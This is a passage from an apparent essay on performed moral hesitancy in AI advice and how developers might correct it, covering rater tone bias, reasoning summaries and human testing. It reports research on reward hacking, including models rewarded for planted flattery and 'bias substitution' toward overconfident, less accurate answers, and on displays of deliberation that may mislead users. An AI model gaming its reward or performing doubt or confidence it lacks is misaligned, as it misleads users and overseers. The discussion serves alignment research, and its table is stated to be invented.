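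Researchers have also tried changing how the reward model learns, and have tested this with planted flattery, such as the phrase "Yes, you are right" in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025). In a similar test, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that an ordinary reward model was generally the least accurate of those compared, particularly when flattery was common in its training data. Moral hesitancy can be worded in many ways, so it would be harder to isolate than a planted phrase.

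A simpler idea is to tell raters to judge the advice separately from its tone. No published study seems to have measured how well this works for moral advice. It may fail because people don't always know what is influencing them. For example, voters on compar:IA were more likely to call a text superficial when it appeared all at once, even though the words were the same.

Developers could remove displays of deliberation and hesitancy before raters see the answers, then apply the raters' choices to the full versions. A separate rating for tone would let developers decide how much warmth should count. Someone would have to check the shortened answers, because a program that deletes "I find this hard" might also delete a necessary condition, such as "unless the director approved the payments".

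### Changing what the user sees

Some remedies need no retraining. Developers who add a pause can label it with the reason, such as "Take ten seconds to reread your question". They can reserve the word "thinking" for when the model is generating text. When a delay comes from real computation, they can give users some control over it. OpenAI has offered a choice of thinking levels in ChatGPT since September 2025.

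When users see only a summary of the reasoning, the developer decides whether that summary reads as a struggle. The prompts in the hiring experiment asked for text that sounded like live thinking. A developer could instead ask for a summary that lists the main reasons, the best argument on the other side and any missing facts, without phrases like "I keep going back and forth". The summary should still report a real change of mind, for example "The first draft advised keeping quiet. The advice changed because other staff could be blamed for the missing money."

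The same approach works for the answer itself. Here is a reply to the woman at the charity with the displays left in:

> I find this really hard, and my heart goes out to you both. I've gone back and forth, and there are no easy answers. On balance, I'd talk to your friend, give her a week to tell the director, and report it yourself if she doesn't. The donors gave that money for other people, and the charity will be more lenient if she confesses. But please be careful. Only you can decide what feels right.

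The next version replaces them with information she can use:

> I'd talk to your friend, give her a week to tell the director, and report it yourself if she doesn't. The donors gave that money for other people, and the charity will probably be more lenient if she confesses. You may lose the friendship either way. If the director approved these payments, I'd advise differently, so I'd find that out first if you can do it without accusing her. Before agreeing to wait, I'd also ask an employment lawyer whether you have a duty to report sooner.

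The second version replaces "This is hard" with a possible loss and a fact that would change the advice, and it replaces "Be careful" with a question for a lawyer. Both versions give the same advice and reasons, but the second tells her more. If she trusted it more, the extra information might be why.

The sentence about the director could itself be a display. Before allowing the assistant to write it, the developer should check that the advice changes when the prompt includes the director's approval of the payments. If tests show that the verdict on this dilemma depends on small changes in wording, the assistant should tell the user: "This is a close call for me. I might advise reporting her at once if you had described it slightly differently." The assistant can't know this from a single run, so the developer would have to supply the information.

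### When plain advice misleads

The second reply sounds surer than the first, so some readers may follow it with less thought. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the AI was wrong half the time, even randomly placed doubt helped people. Performed caution might likewise protect someone from an assistant's poor moral advice by prompting her to ask a wiser friend. Removing that caution could do harm if the assistant can't yet express doubt when it is warranted.

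This argument is a good reason not to remove all hesitation, but it only weakly supports keeping hesitation in every answer. If the advice is usually sound, doubt added at random will also discourage people from following good advice. A confident tone can be just as performed as a hesitant one, and training can produce it by accident.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward model that subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open trivia questions. Multiple-choice scores stayed the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem. Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes.

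They call it *bias substitution* when training stops rewarding one superficial feature and the model turns to another that it still rewards. They use *overcorrection* for training that makes the answers worse without such a shift. They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish either of these from success, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because the trained model will write different answers. They examined 30 published corrections, and none was reported with the evidence needed to tell the difference.

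For moral hesitancy, developers could sort dilemmas by how often the assistant's verdict changes, then compare what it writes before and after the correction. The figures below are invented.

| | Calls an open dilemma close | Calls a settled dilemma close | Claims certainty on an open dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Success | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Overcorrection | 4% | 1% | 10% |
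| Substitution | 4% | 1% | 45% |

A developer who counted only hesitant phrases on settled dilemmas would see an improvement in all three cases, and the biggest in the two failures. Developers also have to sort the dilemmas again after training, since the correction may have changed which ones are open. Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting from at least two different models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. For an assistant that gives advice, developers should also report changes in refusals of dangerous requests and warnings about real risks, since a filter aimed at hesitant wording could easily remove them.

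They also need to test the replies on people. Participants could receive advice on questions with known answers, some of it wrong, in either the old style or the corrected one. If readers of the corrected style follow more of the good advice and no more of the bad, the correction has helped them. If they follow more of both, it has made the assistant more persuasive, and whether they are better off depends on how often the assistant is right. A second group could read moral dilemmas in which one fact would change the advice, and could ask for that fact before deciding. The number who ask would show whether a condition such as "if the director approved these payments" prompts people to check, or whether they skip over it as they might "be careful".
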